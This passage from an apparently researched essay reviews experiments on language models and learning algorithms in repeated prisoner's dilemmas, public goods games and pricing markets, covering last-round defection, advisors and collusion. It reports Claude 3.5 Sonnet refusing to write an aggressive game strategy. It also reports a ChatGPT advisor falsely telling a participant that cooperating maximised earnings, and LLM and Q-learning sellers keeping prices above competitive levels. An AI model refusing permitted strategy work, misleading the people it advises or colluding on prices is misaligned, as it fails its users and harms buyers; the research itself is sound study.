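Unraveling starts when a player expects its rival to defect in the last round. But none of the thirteen scripts for the prisoner's dilemma counts rounds, so none would defect in round ten because it was the last. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Defecting in round nine as well would earn 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 points instead of 32. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is therefore the best reply to a conditional cooperator, and there was no risk that a script would anticipate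 its last-round defection and defect first.

The sixteen smaller models did play each other, five times per pairing in each game. Among them, Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation also held up until round nine and then dropped sharply, so the last-round defection is not an artefact of scripted play. But the models had no memory of earlier games, so unlike Selten and Stoecker's students, they could not learn to defect just before their opponents.

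The figures for the larger models also rest on small samples of 56 to 90 games each. These are enough games to distinguish 57 per cent from zero, but too few to read much into differences of five or ten points.

### A public good with a marked last round

Smaller models may not take even one step of the induction. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. Each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, but each earns more by giving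 nothing, whatever the others do.

In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, and almost no combination of settings produced a decline.

Teo then varied the horizon. The instruction-trained version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a chance of another round than when it gave a fixed length. But within the fixed-length game, its contribution did not depend on the round. Even when the prompt pointed out the last round, the model gave its usual amount at all but one of the settings for randomness, and Teo treats the exception as noise. The smaller models, and those not trained to follow instructions, gave the same amount whatever the horizon.

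Teo concludes that the models look up a response that fits the type of game instead of working through the specific game. This is a plausible reading of the Qwen results, although the work is a draft by a single independent researcher and covers one family of models. He expects backward induction to appear in larger models, citing the last-round defections in Affonso's experiment. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than GPT-4.1 and cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before, while GPT-4.1 almost stopped cooperating in the last round.

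### When the end is a matter of chance

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) held tournaments in which language models and ten classic strategies played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Grim trigger can support cooperation only when the chance of continuing is at least one half, so it can do so when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent but not when it is 75 per cent.

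| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85 | 88 |
| **25%** | 77 | 87 |
| **75%** | 2 | 96 |

As the theory suggests, Google's model stopped cooperating when cooperation could no longer benefit it. OpenAI's model cooperated most when matches were expected to be shortest. In the tournament, strategies with above-average scores multiplied from one phase to the next. In the 75 per cent condition, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

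Both models wrote a short explanation for each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the explanations. In the 75 per cent condition, Gemini referred to the horizon in nearly all of them and almost never cooperated. Across all the tournaments, including two with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's models cooperated 91 per cent of the time when they referred to the horizon and 84 per cent when they didn't. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance of the game ending but cooperated to build trust in case it continued.

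Each tournament ran only once, and the models are small for their time. The difference between 2 and 96 per cent is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences may be.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared known and uncertain ends by repeating Dal Bó's experiment with six models. Some sessions had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. In others, the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives the same lengths on average. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices. The column for all models also includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

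| Horizon | People | All models | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 round** | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 25 |
| **Chance of 0** | 9 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 63 |
| **2 rounds** | 10 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 38 |
| **Chance of 1/2** | 27 | 38 | 9 | 2 | 100 | 65 |
| **4 rounds** | 21 | 24 | 3 | 2 | 31 | 41 |
| **Chance of 3/4** | 38 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 99 | 66 |

A one-round game is the same as a game with zero chance of a second round, and people treated the two alike. The models cooperated twice as often when the game was described as having a zero chance of continuing. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38 to 100 per cent. When the chance of continuing rose from 1/2 to 3/4, people cooperated more but the models did not. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to the mention of future rounds but hardly to their probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash did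 respond to the probability in the tournaments, so this conclusion does not hold for every model.

These averages show that an announced length reduces cooperation in some language models, as it does in people, and that a model may react to the type of horizon without working out what it implies. They cover whole games, so they cannot show whether anyone defected in the last of four rounds.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

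Some models get additional training to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If reasoning reveals the advantage of defecting, these reasoning models should cooperate less than ordinary ones. According to Teo's summary, two 2025 studies, one by Li and Shirado and the other by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games, meaning that they keep their own tokens and collect a share of everybody else's.

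Zheng and colleagues found that the OpenAI and DeepSeek models that reason at length cooperated less than those that don't. OpenAI's o1 cooperated in 0 to 9 per cent of cases, against 22 to 48 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in 0 to 2 per cent, against 3 to 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. In a game of known length, backward induction leads to defection in every round. But o1 and R1 also defected when the chance of another round was 3/4. The payoffs were 100 for defecting on a cooperator, 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation in equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 0.54. Defecting may still have been reasonable, since most of the models that o1 and R1 played against cooperated less than half the time.

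Claude 3.7, which Zheng and colleagues ran with extended reasoning, does not fit this pattern. It cooperated in 25 to 66 per cent of cases, and it cooperated more often than Claude 3.5 in games of two or four rounds.

Affonso's newer data do not support a general effect either. He tested three pairs of models in which one reasons at length and the other does not.

| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
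|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 31.0 | 36.6 |

The percentages are average cooperation over all the cooperation games. Long reasoning made the models better at thinking ahead, raising the scores of all three pairs in games that test strategic depth, but it didn't make them noticeably less cooperative. Among these pairs, the developer affected cooperation more than the reasoning did.

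These results don't settle the matter, because Affonso tested each of the larger models in only one setting and lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as running without long reasoning. Nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 would still cooperate in round ten after reasoning at length about it. The averages also don't show how the models played at the end of the game, where reasoning should matter most. It is fair to conclude that reasoning models defected more in several 2025 experiments, and that this was a feature of particular models, not of reasoning as such.

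### Wording and model versions

DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in at most 2 per cent of cases in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and in 37 per cent in Affonso's. The two experiments used different games, payoffs and prompts. Zheng and colleagues told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), taking part in a research project, while Affonso gave the models no role. Either the games and payoffs or the prompts could have affected cooperation, and the two experiments don't separate their effects.

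Wording also affected behaviour elsewhere. Models behaved differently when told there was zero chance of another round than when told the game lasted one round, although the two descriptions are equivalent. A few lines of instruction also changed GPT-4's prices substantially. In Teo's public goods game, describing the situation as competitive led the larger models to contribute less and the smaller ones to contribute more. Affonso had planned to test cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run these tests at scale. His results therefore describe how the models play an abstract game with neutral labels. A model that acts for a company with a named rival and an assigned objective might play differently.

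Behaviour also changes from one release to the next. OpenAI's small models went from 50 per cent cooperation with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models went from 8 to 57 per cent over four versions. Affonso presents these as opposite trends, but neighbouring versions of each company's larger models moved the other way. Cooperation rose from 23 per cent of cases with GPT-5.3 to 48 per cent with GPT-5.4, and fell from 56 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro to 36 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Last-round cooperation also changed between versions, from 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59 per cent with its successor.

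Developers do not announce such changes and probably do not intend most of them. A finding about how a model behaves near the end of a game therefore holds for one version and one description of the game, and is weak evidence about the next release.

### One step of the induction

Several models distinguish the last round from earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost always defected in it, and another model's stated reason for defecting in the third of three rounds was that there were no future rounds. This supports the weak version of the prediction that real agents defect near a known end. The Claude models are the main exception, as they cooperated in the last round far more often than people do.

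The strong version, in which cooperation collapses back to the first round, has much less support. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout, so it had no cooperation to unravel. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never cooperated either, and it did not behave as if it were counting back from the end. The models that did cooperate did so less over the rounds, but partly because they were responding to opponents who had defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight, so it took only one step of the backward induction.

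A more demanding test would let two such models play each other and remember earlier games. If both plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, a model that foresaw this could earn 2 points more by defecting in round nine, the same small gain that slowly led people to defect earlier. It is not yet known whether language models would take that extra step faster, because they can reason their way to it, or not at all, because they stop once they have found a plan that works. The existing experiments are a better guide to a contest that ends only once, since the models in them also reach the end without practice. Those models tended to cooperate until the final round or close to it, when some defected and others kept cooperating. They were choosing their own moves in a game, which is a different task from advising someone else on whether to cooperate.

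## What an advisor would recommend to one player

An advisor recommends a course of action to one player, its client, who makes the decision and receives the payoff. When a language model cooperates in the last round of its own game, that choice may reflect a preference for fairness. If it recommended the same move to a client who wanted as many points as possible, she would score 2 points fewer than by defecting if her rival cooperated, and 1 point fewer if her rival defected.

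### One round and ten rounds

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns the client more whatever the rival does, so the advisor needs no information about him. The advisor should therefore tell a client who cares only about her own points to defect. If she also cares about the rival's welfare or her own conscience, the payoff table leaves out some of what she values, and the advisor should ask her about this before recommending a move.

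In a ten-round game, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round if the rival plays grim trigger, and never to cooperate if the rival always defects. The advisor therefore has to estimate how likely each type of rival is, and the reputation calculation suggests that even a small chance of meeting a conditional cooperator justifies cooperating at the start.

### How far to follow the chain

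Suppose each player cooperates until a planned round, or until the other defects, and defects from then on. The client then does best to defect one round before her rival plans to, but he may expect this and plan to defect a round before she does. The table shows this chain of reasoning for a ten-round game, starting from a player who never defects first.

| Steps of reasoning | Advice | Client's total if the rival takes one step fewer | Client's total if the rival takes as many |
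|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Never defect first | – | 30 |
| **1** | Defect from round 10 | 32 | 28 |
| **2** | Defect from round 9 | 30 | 26 |
| **3** | Defect from round 8 | 28 | 24 |
| **10** | Defect from round 1 | 14 | 10 |

An advisor who stops after one step recommends defecting only at the end, while one who follows the whole chain of reasoning recommends defecting immediately. Both calculate correctly but disagree about how far the rival will reason. Each step gains a client 2 points if only her side takes it, but both players lose 2 points if both sides take it.

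Economists describe such differences with level-k models. As Teo explains, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and equilibrium is the limit as the steps continue forever. In the standard test, people pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0, but first guesses cluster near 37, which fits one or two steps from a starting point of 50. In a study by Alekseenko and co-authors that Teo summarises, frontier language models guessed around 18. The best guess against people who average 37 is about 25, so the models guessed too low. An advisor that overrated a human rival in the same way would tell its client to defect too early.

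A learning agent needs trials to learn each step, and even people need many games to take one. An advisor can work through all ten steps in a paragraph, even for a contest that will happen only once. But the learner's estimates reflect what its rival actually did, while the advisor's tenth step rests on a guess about what the rival thinks the client thinks, and so on.

### What would stop the chain

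Doubt about the rival's reasoning favours waiting, because the client can lose more by defecting too early than by defecting too late. She loses 2 points for each round she defects too early, but at most 3 points in total if she defects too late. Suppose the advisor knows nothing about the rival's plan and treats each of the ten rounds as equally likely for his first defection. Defecting from round eight then earns the client 18.5 points on average, slightly more than defecting from round seven or nine (18.4 each) and much more than defecting from round one (13.6). To recommend immediate defection, the advisor would need good reason to think that the rival will defect almost immediately.

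An uncertain end removes the chain's starting point, since there is no final defection for the other side to pre-empt.

The advisor can also recommend a conditional plan instead of a move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, drawing on game theory. When the game was presented as a story about academics deciding whether to share their findings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. A client might therefore get a cooperative plan because the advisor refused to write an aggressive one.

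The client's plan to retaliate deters her rival only if he knows about it, believes it and has rounds left in which she could punish him, so it cannot deter him in the last round. But if he can read her plan and she cannot change it, she could commit to cooperating only if his plan also cooperates with hers, which can support cooperation even in a single round. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models write their strategies as programs that their opponents could read. In its repeated games, however, opponents used the code to prepare for later rounds, when the player might run different code, and the prompt pointed out that a player could write code to mislead.

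Finally, the advisor can tell its client to propose an agreement in which both players accept a penalty F for defecting and an inspector detects each defection with probability v. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 5 − vF on average instead of 5, so cooperating, which earns 3, is better whenever vF is above 2. Defecting on a defector is also worse than cooperating, since 1 − vF is then below 0. If the inspector catches half of all defections, the penalty must exceed 4 points. If the agreement covers round ten, the players have no reason to defect there, and so no reason to defect earlier. This calculation does not show whether AI developers could verify one another's conduct well enough.

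Communication can also help, even when nothing penalizes a broken promise. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner and cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not communicate. A single exchange of messages before play raised this to 84 per cent, and further exchanges before every round added less than one percentage point. When cooperation broke down, the human almost always defected first. An advisor might therefore recommend opening with a proposal to cooperate, but should warn that the incentive to defect remains if breaking a promise carries no penalty.

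### A theorem on agents that reason

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which reasoning agents reach an equilibrium without special training. Each agent starts with a list of strategies its rival might use and a probability for each. After every round, it revises the probabilities based on the rival's move. It then draws one strategy according to those probabilities and plays the best reply to it over the rest of the game. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because the models produce their answers by sampling.

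The theorem is that play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. It assumes that the game has no last round and that every agent sees all past moves. Each agent's list must include the rival's actual strategy, and the moves the agent observes must eventually rule out any other strategy that would call for a different reply. Kang also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. The main version assumes known payoffs, and an extension covers agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy experience.

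Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. Kang proves separately that agents which predict only the rival's next move and respond to it settle on an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. An advisor that looked only one round ahead would therefore recommend defection even where cooperation is better in the long run.

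Kang tested this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. They played at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its rival to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200 of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that evaluated whole plans kept to the cooperative path 99.5 per cent of the time. Agents that answered directly, or that predicted one move ahead, never did. When the agents had to infer their payoffs, the rates were 72.7 per cent for agents that evaluated whole plans, 15 per cent for those that predicted one move ahead and zero for those that answered directly.

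Kang gave the planners both the favourable belief and the strategies to choose from. The experiment therefore shows that such an agent can carry out a cooperative plan, but not whether an advisor would come to expect cooperation on its own. It also has little bearing on unraveling. In a ten-round game every equilibrium leads to constant defection, and "eventually" may take more than ten rounds. Kang describes a matched fixed-length control, but the main text reports no results for it.

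### When both clients ask the same model

Suppose the client and her rival ask the same model the same question, and both follow its advice. If the model always gives the same answer, they will either both cooperate and earn 3 each or both defect and earn 1 each. This seems to be a reason for the model to recommend cooperation.

Under standard game theory, the model should advise the client to defect. It advises her and her rival in separate conversations, and what it tells her has no effect on what it tells him. Whatever he has heard, she earns more by defecting. A shared advisor can coordinate players, but only if each player wants to follow the advice when the others follow theirs, a condition known as correlated equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, only advice to defect meets this condition. A client who was told to cooperate and expected her rival to cooperate would earn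 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

An advisor who reasons from correlated choices treats the client's own choice as evidence of what the rival will do. Let r be the chance that the rival makes the same choice as the client. Her expected payoff is 3r if she cooperates and r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r if she defects. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent), and two copies of one model could easily agree more often than that.

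The two sides can accept the same payoffs and the same r and still disagree about whether the client should cooperate because doing so is evidence that her rival will, even though it does not cause him to. Philosophers have the same dispute about Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or that box and a second one holding a small guaranteed reward. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds the guaranteed reward, but people who take only the closed box tend to find the prize.

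In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem. They gave up the guaranteed reward, known as one-boxing, more often when an AI made the prediction than when a random system did. Both one-boxers and two-boxers credited the AI with predicting their choices, so believing in the correlation did not settle the choice, as the philosophical dispute would suggest. In a version with five rounds, one-boxing held steady when the AI always predicted it and declined when the AI always predicted two-boxing.

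Even for someone who accepts reasoning from correlated choices, sharing a model may not be enough to justify cooperating. Suppose both clients know that it recommends cooperation 60 per cent of the time, at random and independently in each conversation. A client then learns nothing from her own advice about the advice her rival gets, and defecting is better whether or not she reasons from correlated choices. Her advice is informative only if she is unsure how often the model recommends cooperation. The clients may also word their questions differently or ignore the answers. If the rival follows advice to cooperate with probability c and otherwise defects, a client who follows it earns 3c on average. When c is below one third, this is less than the 1 point she would get if both defected.

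The two views do agree on which policy a developer should choose for all copies of the model. That choice determines both recommendations, and 3 points for each client are better than 1. But a model that followed this policy would be serving its clients jointly. Each client would do better individually if her advisor told her to defect while her rival's advisor told him to cooperate.

Cooperation among copies of a model is weak evidence that the model reasons in this way. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied groups of language models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which members pay into a common fund to avert a shared loss. In a group of identical copies, a model that responds to the stakes can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule, so the study also tested the models with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. No model switched to contributing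 nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. A client who followed such a model's advice would keep contributing at a loss.

### Sellers who share a price advisor

Some rival firms already take advice from the same pricing software. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) describes an investigation by US authorities into whether New Jersey hotels used the same software to coordinate. The hotels replied that the software's recommendations were not binding. Hunold and Werner tested in the laboratory whether non-binding recommendations can raise prices.

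Sellers in groups of three each chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. The seller with the lowest price served all 30 buyers, and sellers who tied for the lowest price shared them. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another. A third of the 162 participants received no advice. The rest were split equally between two versions of an algorithm, which gave all three sellers in a group the same recommendation each round. These sellers knew that the algorithm aimed to raise their joint profits.

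One version recommended a price of 10 until somebody deviated, then a price of 1 for three rounds, then 10 again. At a price of 10, each seller earns 100 points a round. A seller who charges 9 instead earns 270, a gain of 170. During the punishment each seller earns 10, 90 less than before. At a discount factor of 0.95, the undercutter loses about 167 points over two rounds of punishment and about 244 over three. Three rounds are therefore the shortest punishment that deters undercutting, and following the advice is an equilibrium.

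After a price cut, the softer version recommended the lowest price of the previous round, and it returned to 10 once all three sellers charged the same price. Under this rule, a seller who charges 9 gains 170 points and, if everybody follows the advice, loses only 10 in the next round, so an advisor to a single seller would recommend undercutting.

The table shows the average market price in the lowest, median and highest of the six groups in each condition.

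| Group | No advice | Three-round punishment | Soft punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| **Median** | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| **Highest** | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |

Sellers followed the advice only in part. When the recommended price rose by 1, their own prices rose by 0.2 to 0.57. On average, they set prices 3.55 below the recommendation when it was 10 and 1.77 above it when they were advised to punish, so they cut prices more readily than advised and punished less. Advice with the three-round punishment did not change the average price, but it made outcomes more varied and lowered prices among sellers who were less inclined to retaliate against unfair treatment. Advice with soft punishment lowered prices. In a market without a known end, then, an advisor that recommended an equilibrium strategy to every player did not reliably produce collusion.

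Harrington (2024) studies rivals who adopt the same company's pricing algorithm. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinated the decision to adopt, but should not depend on that number if each decided independently. Sharing the software does not have this effect without an agreement between the clients.

### People advised by chatbots

*AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) tested advice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Of 500 American participants, 400 could chat with ChatGPT for up to four minutes before choosing, and nearly all did. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote either cooperation or defection. Some participants knew about this bias, and all who had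 a chatbot knew that the other player had access to the same one.

Among participants who did not know about the bias, the chatbot that promoted defection changed what people chose, and both versions changed what they expected the other player to do. Aharon and colleagues had predicted that people who knew about the bias would ignore the advice, but the advice shifted their choices and beliefs too. An advisor can therefore influence cooperation even where honest advice would be to defect. The chatbot that promoted cooperation told one participant that cooperating would maximise their potential earnings, which is false in this game.

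*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) compared advice from people and from generative AI in three one-round games. Human advice increased cooperation in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates, and it increased contributions to a public good. According to the published version, AI advice also made people more prosocial, but less so than human advice, which players were willing to pay more for.

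A client who delegates a decision gives up the final say. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people cooperated less when ChatGPT made their partner's decision. The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reports that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 49 per cent when an AI decided for the partner and 57 per cent when a person did. People did not react badly when they were unsure whether a person or the model had decided, and they often delegated their own decisions to it. A client who delegates openly may therefore lose some of her rival's cooperation, but private advice need not have that effect.

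None of these experiments gave people advice in a game of several rounds with a known end, which is where the unraveling argument applies. They also do not show whether a language model recommends to a client what it would play itself. A direct test would have the model play a ten-round game in some sessions and advise a person playing the same game in others. The researchers could record the round in which the model first defected or recommended defecting, whether clients waited until the recommended round, and whether the advice changed when the model learned that it was advising both sides.

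## What happens when markets change or rivals differ

In Calvano's main experiment, two sellers with equal costs faced the same demand in every period, and each met the same rival throughout. Calvano and colleagues, and several economists after them, changed these conditions one at a time. Some changes barely reduced collusion, while others almost eliminated it.

### Random demand, new rivals and changing costs

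To vary demand, Calvano and colleagues replaced the 1 in the demand formula, which represents the option of buying neither product, with a random number. In their most variable version it was 0.37, 1 or 2.72 with equal probability, so 93, 83 or 64 per cent of buyers would buy something if both sellers charged 1.78. The agents set their prices without knowing which number would come up. The profit gain fell from 85 to 70 per cent in this version and to 80 per cent in a milder one.

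These agents could still see each other's prices, so they could tell a bad period from a rival's price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) summarises a later experiment by Calvano and co-authors in which firms chose quantities and saw only the market price. That price could be low because demand was weak or because a rival had produced more. The algorithms still colluded, with temporary price wars after unexpectedly low prices.

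Collusion weakened more when a competitor came and went. Calvano and colleagues added a firm that entered or left the market at random and stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain fell below 60 per cent. In fewer than 10 per cent of sessions, compared with about half in the main experiment, both sellers were playing a best reply at the prices they charged. Punishments were mild, and cutting the price was often profitable. Much of the remaining collusion therefore can't have depended on the threat of punishment.

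There is less evidence on changing costs. Ye cites a 2021 simulation by Ballestero in which algorithms colluded even though costs varied randomly. But the sellers took turns setting prices, and Calvano and colleagues point out that committing to a price for a while may itself make coordination easier. The result may not hold when sellers set prices at the same time.

### Why booms tempt sellers to cheat

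When sellers don't know demand in advance, no period is a better time to cheat than any other. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) asked what happens when sellers can see a boom before they set their prices. Ye's market illustrates their answer. Production costs nothing, everyone buys from the cheaper seller, and sellers who charge the same price share the buyers equally. At a price of p, total sales are 6 − p in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, and slumps and booms are equally likely in every period.

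| | Monopoly price | Each seller's profit | Extra profit from undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slump** | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Boom** | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A seller that charges slightly less than its rival takes the whole market and doubles its profit. Suppose that both then charge the competitive price of zero for good. The undercutter loses 8.5 points per period on average, the midpoint of 4.5 and 12.5. This loss is the same whether it cheated in a boom or a slump, because demand in one period doesn't affect demand in the next. Only the gain from cheating differs. Cheating in a boom does not pay if

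12.5 ≤ 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 12.5/21, or about 0.595.

At δ = 0.55, future profits are worth 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 periods of average profit. Undercutting in a boom then costs a seller about 10.4 points in later profits, too little to deter a gain of 12.5. But the sellers can still collude by charging less in booms, which reduces the gain from undercutting. If each earns x in a boom, undercutting gains x and costs 1.22 × (4.5 + x)/2 in later profits. The two are equal at x = 7.07, which corresponds to a boom price of about 1.70, while the slump price can stay at 3. The boom price drops below the slump price once δ is under 0.583, and collusion becomes impossible when δ is under one half.

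Cooperation can therefore survive rising stakes if the players can reduce the gain from cheating. They can do this by accepting a smaller benefit from cooperation in the periods when cheating is most tempting.

### How Q-learners handled booms

Ye tested this with Q-learning agents that saw current demand and the previous period's prices and chose among eleven prices from 0 to 5. He trained 1,000 pairs at each discount factor from 0.60 to 0.99.

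At δ = 0.96, both agents kept one price through booms and slumps in 49 per cent of sessions, the most common outcome. That price averaged 2.66 and earned them 81 per cent of monopoly profits. When Ye made one agent undercut by 0.5, the cut was profitable in only 17 per cent of cases in a slump and 31 per cent in a boom, when there was most to gain from cheating. The agents responded to a cut with several periods of low prices, then jumped back to the old price.

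Theory predicts higher prices in booms for sellers this patient, but only 28 per cent of the sessions followed that pattern. Ye attributes the constant prices to the agents' memory, which held the last prices but not the demand at the time. When he let the agents remember past demand too, 57 per cent of sessions had higher prices in booms.

At δ = 0.76, prices were lower in booms in about half the sessions, averaging 1.05 against 2.11 in slumps. The agents earned 40 per cent of monopoly profits. This only partly supports Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, though Ye interprets it as support. Under that theory, sellers with δ = 0.76 could charge the monopoly price even in booms, since the threshold is 0.595. Undercutting was profitable about 55 per cent of the time, so the low boom prices did not remove the incentive to cheat.

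Ye's account of the learning process is more convincing. As the agents explore, they learn that undercutting is most profitable in booms, and their rivals respond with lower prices until a price war has eliminated most of the boom profit. Larger payoffs change a Q-learner's estimates more with each trial, so the agents learn the advantage of undercutting more easily when the stakes are high.

Ye also varied who could see the level of demand. The table gives profits as a percentage of monopoly profits for the most common pricing pattern in each case.

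| Who sees demand | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sellers** | 81 | 40 |
| **Neither seller** | 83 | 43 |
| **One seller** | 78 | 23 |

Patient sellers colluded even when only one could see demand. At δ = 0.76, however, collusion had practically disappeared, as the uninformed agent could not tell a lower boom price from cheating and responded with low prices. The 23 per cent is about what two sellers would earn by always charging 0.5, the lowest price above zero, which is itself a competitive outcome on this price list.

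### Sellers with unequal costs

Economists usually expect differences between sellers to make collusion harder, because the sellers must agree on how to divide the profits as well as on how high to set prices. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering one seller's cost from 1 to 0.25 while keeping the other's at 1. Under competition, the low-cost seller would then make 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined sales. The profit gain fell only from 85 to 71 per cent. Differences in demand for the two products had similar effects.

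The high-cost seller benefited proportionally more from collusion. The ratio of its profit to what it would have earned under competition was 44 per cent higher than its rival's. Maximising joint profit would have required shifting sales to the low-cost seller. Because the sellers could not pay each other, this could have left the high-cost seller worse off than under competition. The agents instead settled on prices that sacrificed some joint profit but gave both a reason to keep colluding. Unequal sellers can evidently cooperate if the weaker one gets a large enough share.

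### Unequal patience and information

Differences in patience directly affect the incentive to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger supports cooperation only if both players have a discount factor of at least one half. A player who cares only about the current round will defect, and the other then has no reason to cooperate.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with language models in Calvano's market. Each seller was a copy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and its prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). In another condition, both sellers were patient, but one could not see its rival's past prices. The researchers ran each condition ten times with DeepSeek and repeated some conditions five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

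The prices below are averages from their experiments. The profit gains, in per cent, are calculated from the market's demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the average price.

| Sellers | DeepSeek price | Profit gain | GPT-5-mini price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 | 91 | 2.31 | 14 |
| **One impatient** | 1.62 | 49 | 2.00 | 96 |
| **One without the rival's prices** | 1.58 | 36 | 2.09 | 83 |
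| **Both impatient** | 1.47 | 0 | 1.05 | below 0 |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory. Patient sellers charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price of 1.47, impatient sellers charged the competitive price, and mixed pairs charged prices in between. But the mixed pairs may not have been colluding. In one typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. A seller interested only in immediate profit would charge about 1.55 against a rival at 1.65, since a high price from one seller makes a higher price profitable for the other. A patient seller that refuses to compete can therefore keep prices above 1.47 without its rival's cooperation.

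Judging by its profits, GPT-5-mini does not seem to show the same pattern, although Keppo and colleagues conclude that it does because its prices were also highest when both sellers were patient. A price of 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price of 1.93 that it drives many buyers away, and two patient sellers earned little more than they would have under competition. Pairs with one impatient or uninformed seller did much better. The impatient sellers also failed to maximise immediate profit, because the best reply to a price of 1.05 is about 1.33. GPT-5-mini seems to have charged more because it was patient and undercut because it was impatient, with little regard for profit in either case.

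A simple extension of grim trigger explains the effect of hiding prices. Suppose a player notices a defection only with probability ρ. A defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each later round only if the other player has noticed. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 if the other player notices every defection, 0.67 if half go unnoticed and 0.8 if three quarters do. The threshold for each player depends on how well her rival can observe her, not how well she can observe him. In the DeepSeek experiment, the seller without price data settled at 1.60 in a typical run, and its better-informed rival undercut it at 1.55.

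### More than two sellers

Adding sellers makes cheating more tempting because a price cut attracts customers from more rivals. Having more sellers made collusion harder for Q-learners and eventually for language models. The table shows the profit gains of Calvano's Q-learners and the prices of Keppo's patient DeepSeek sellers.

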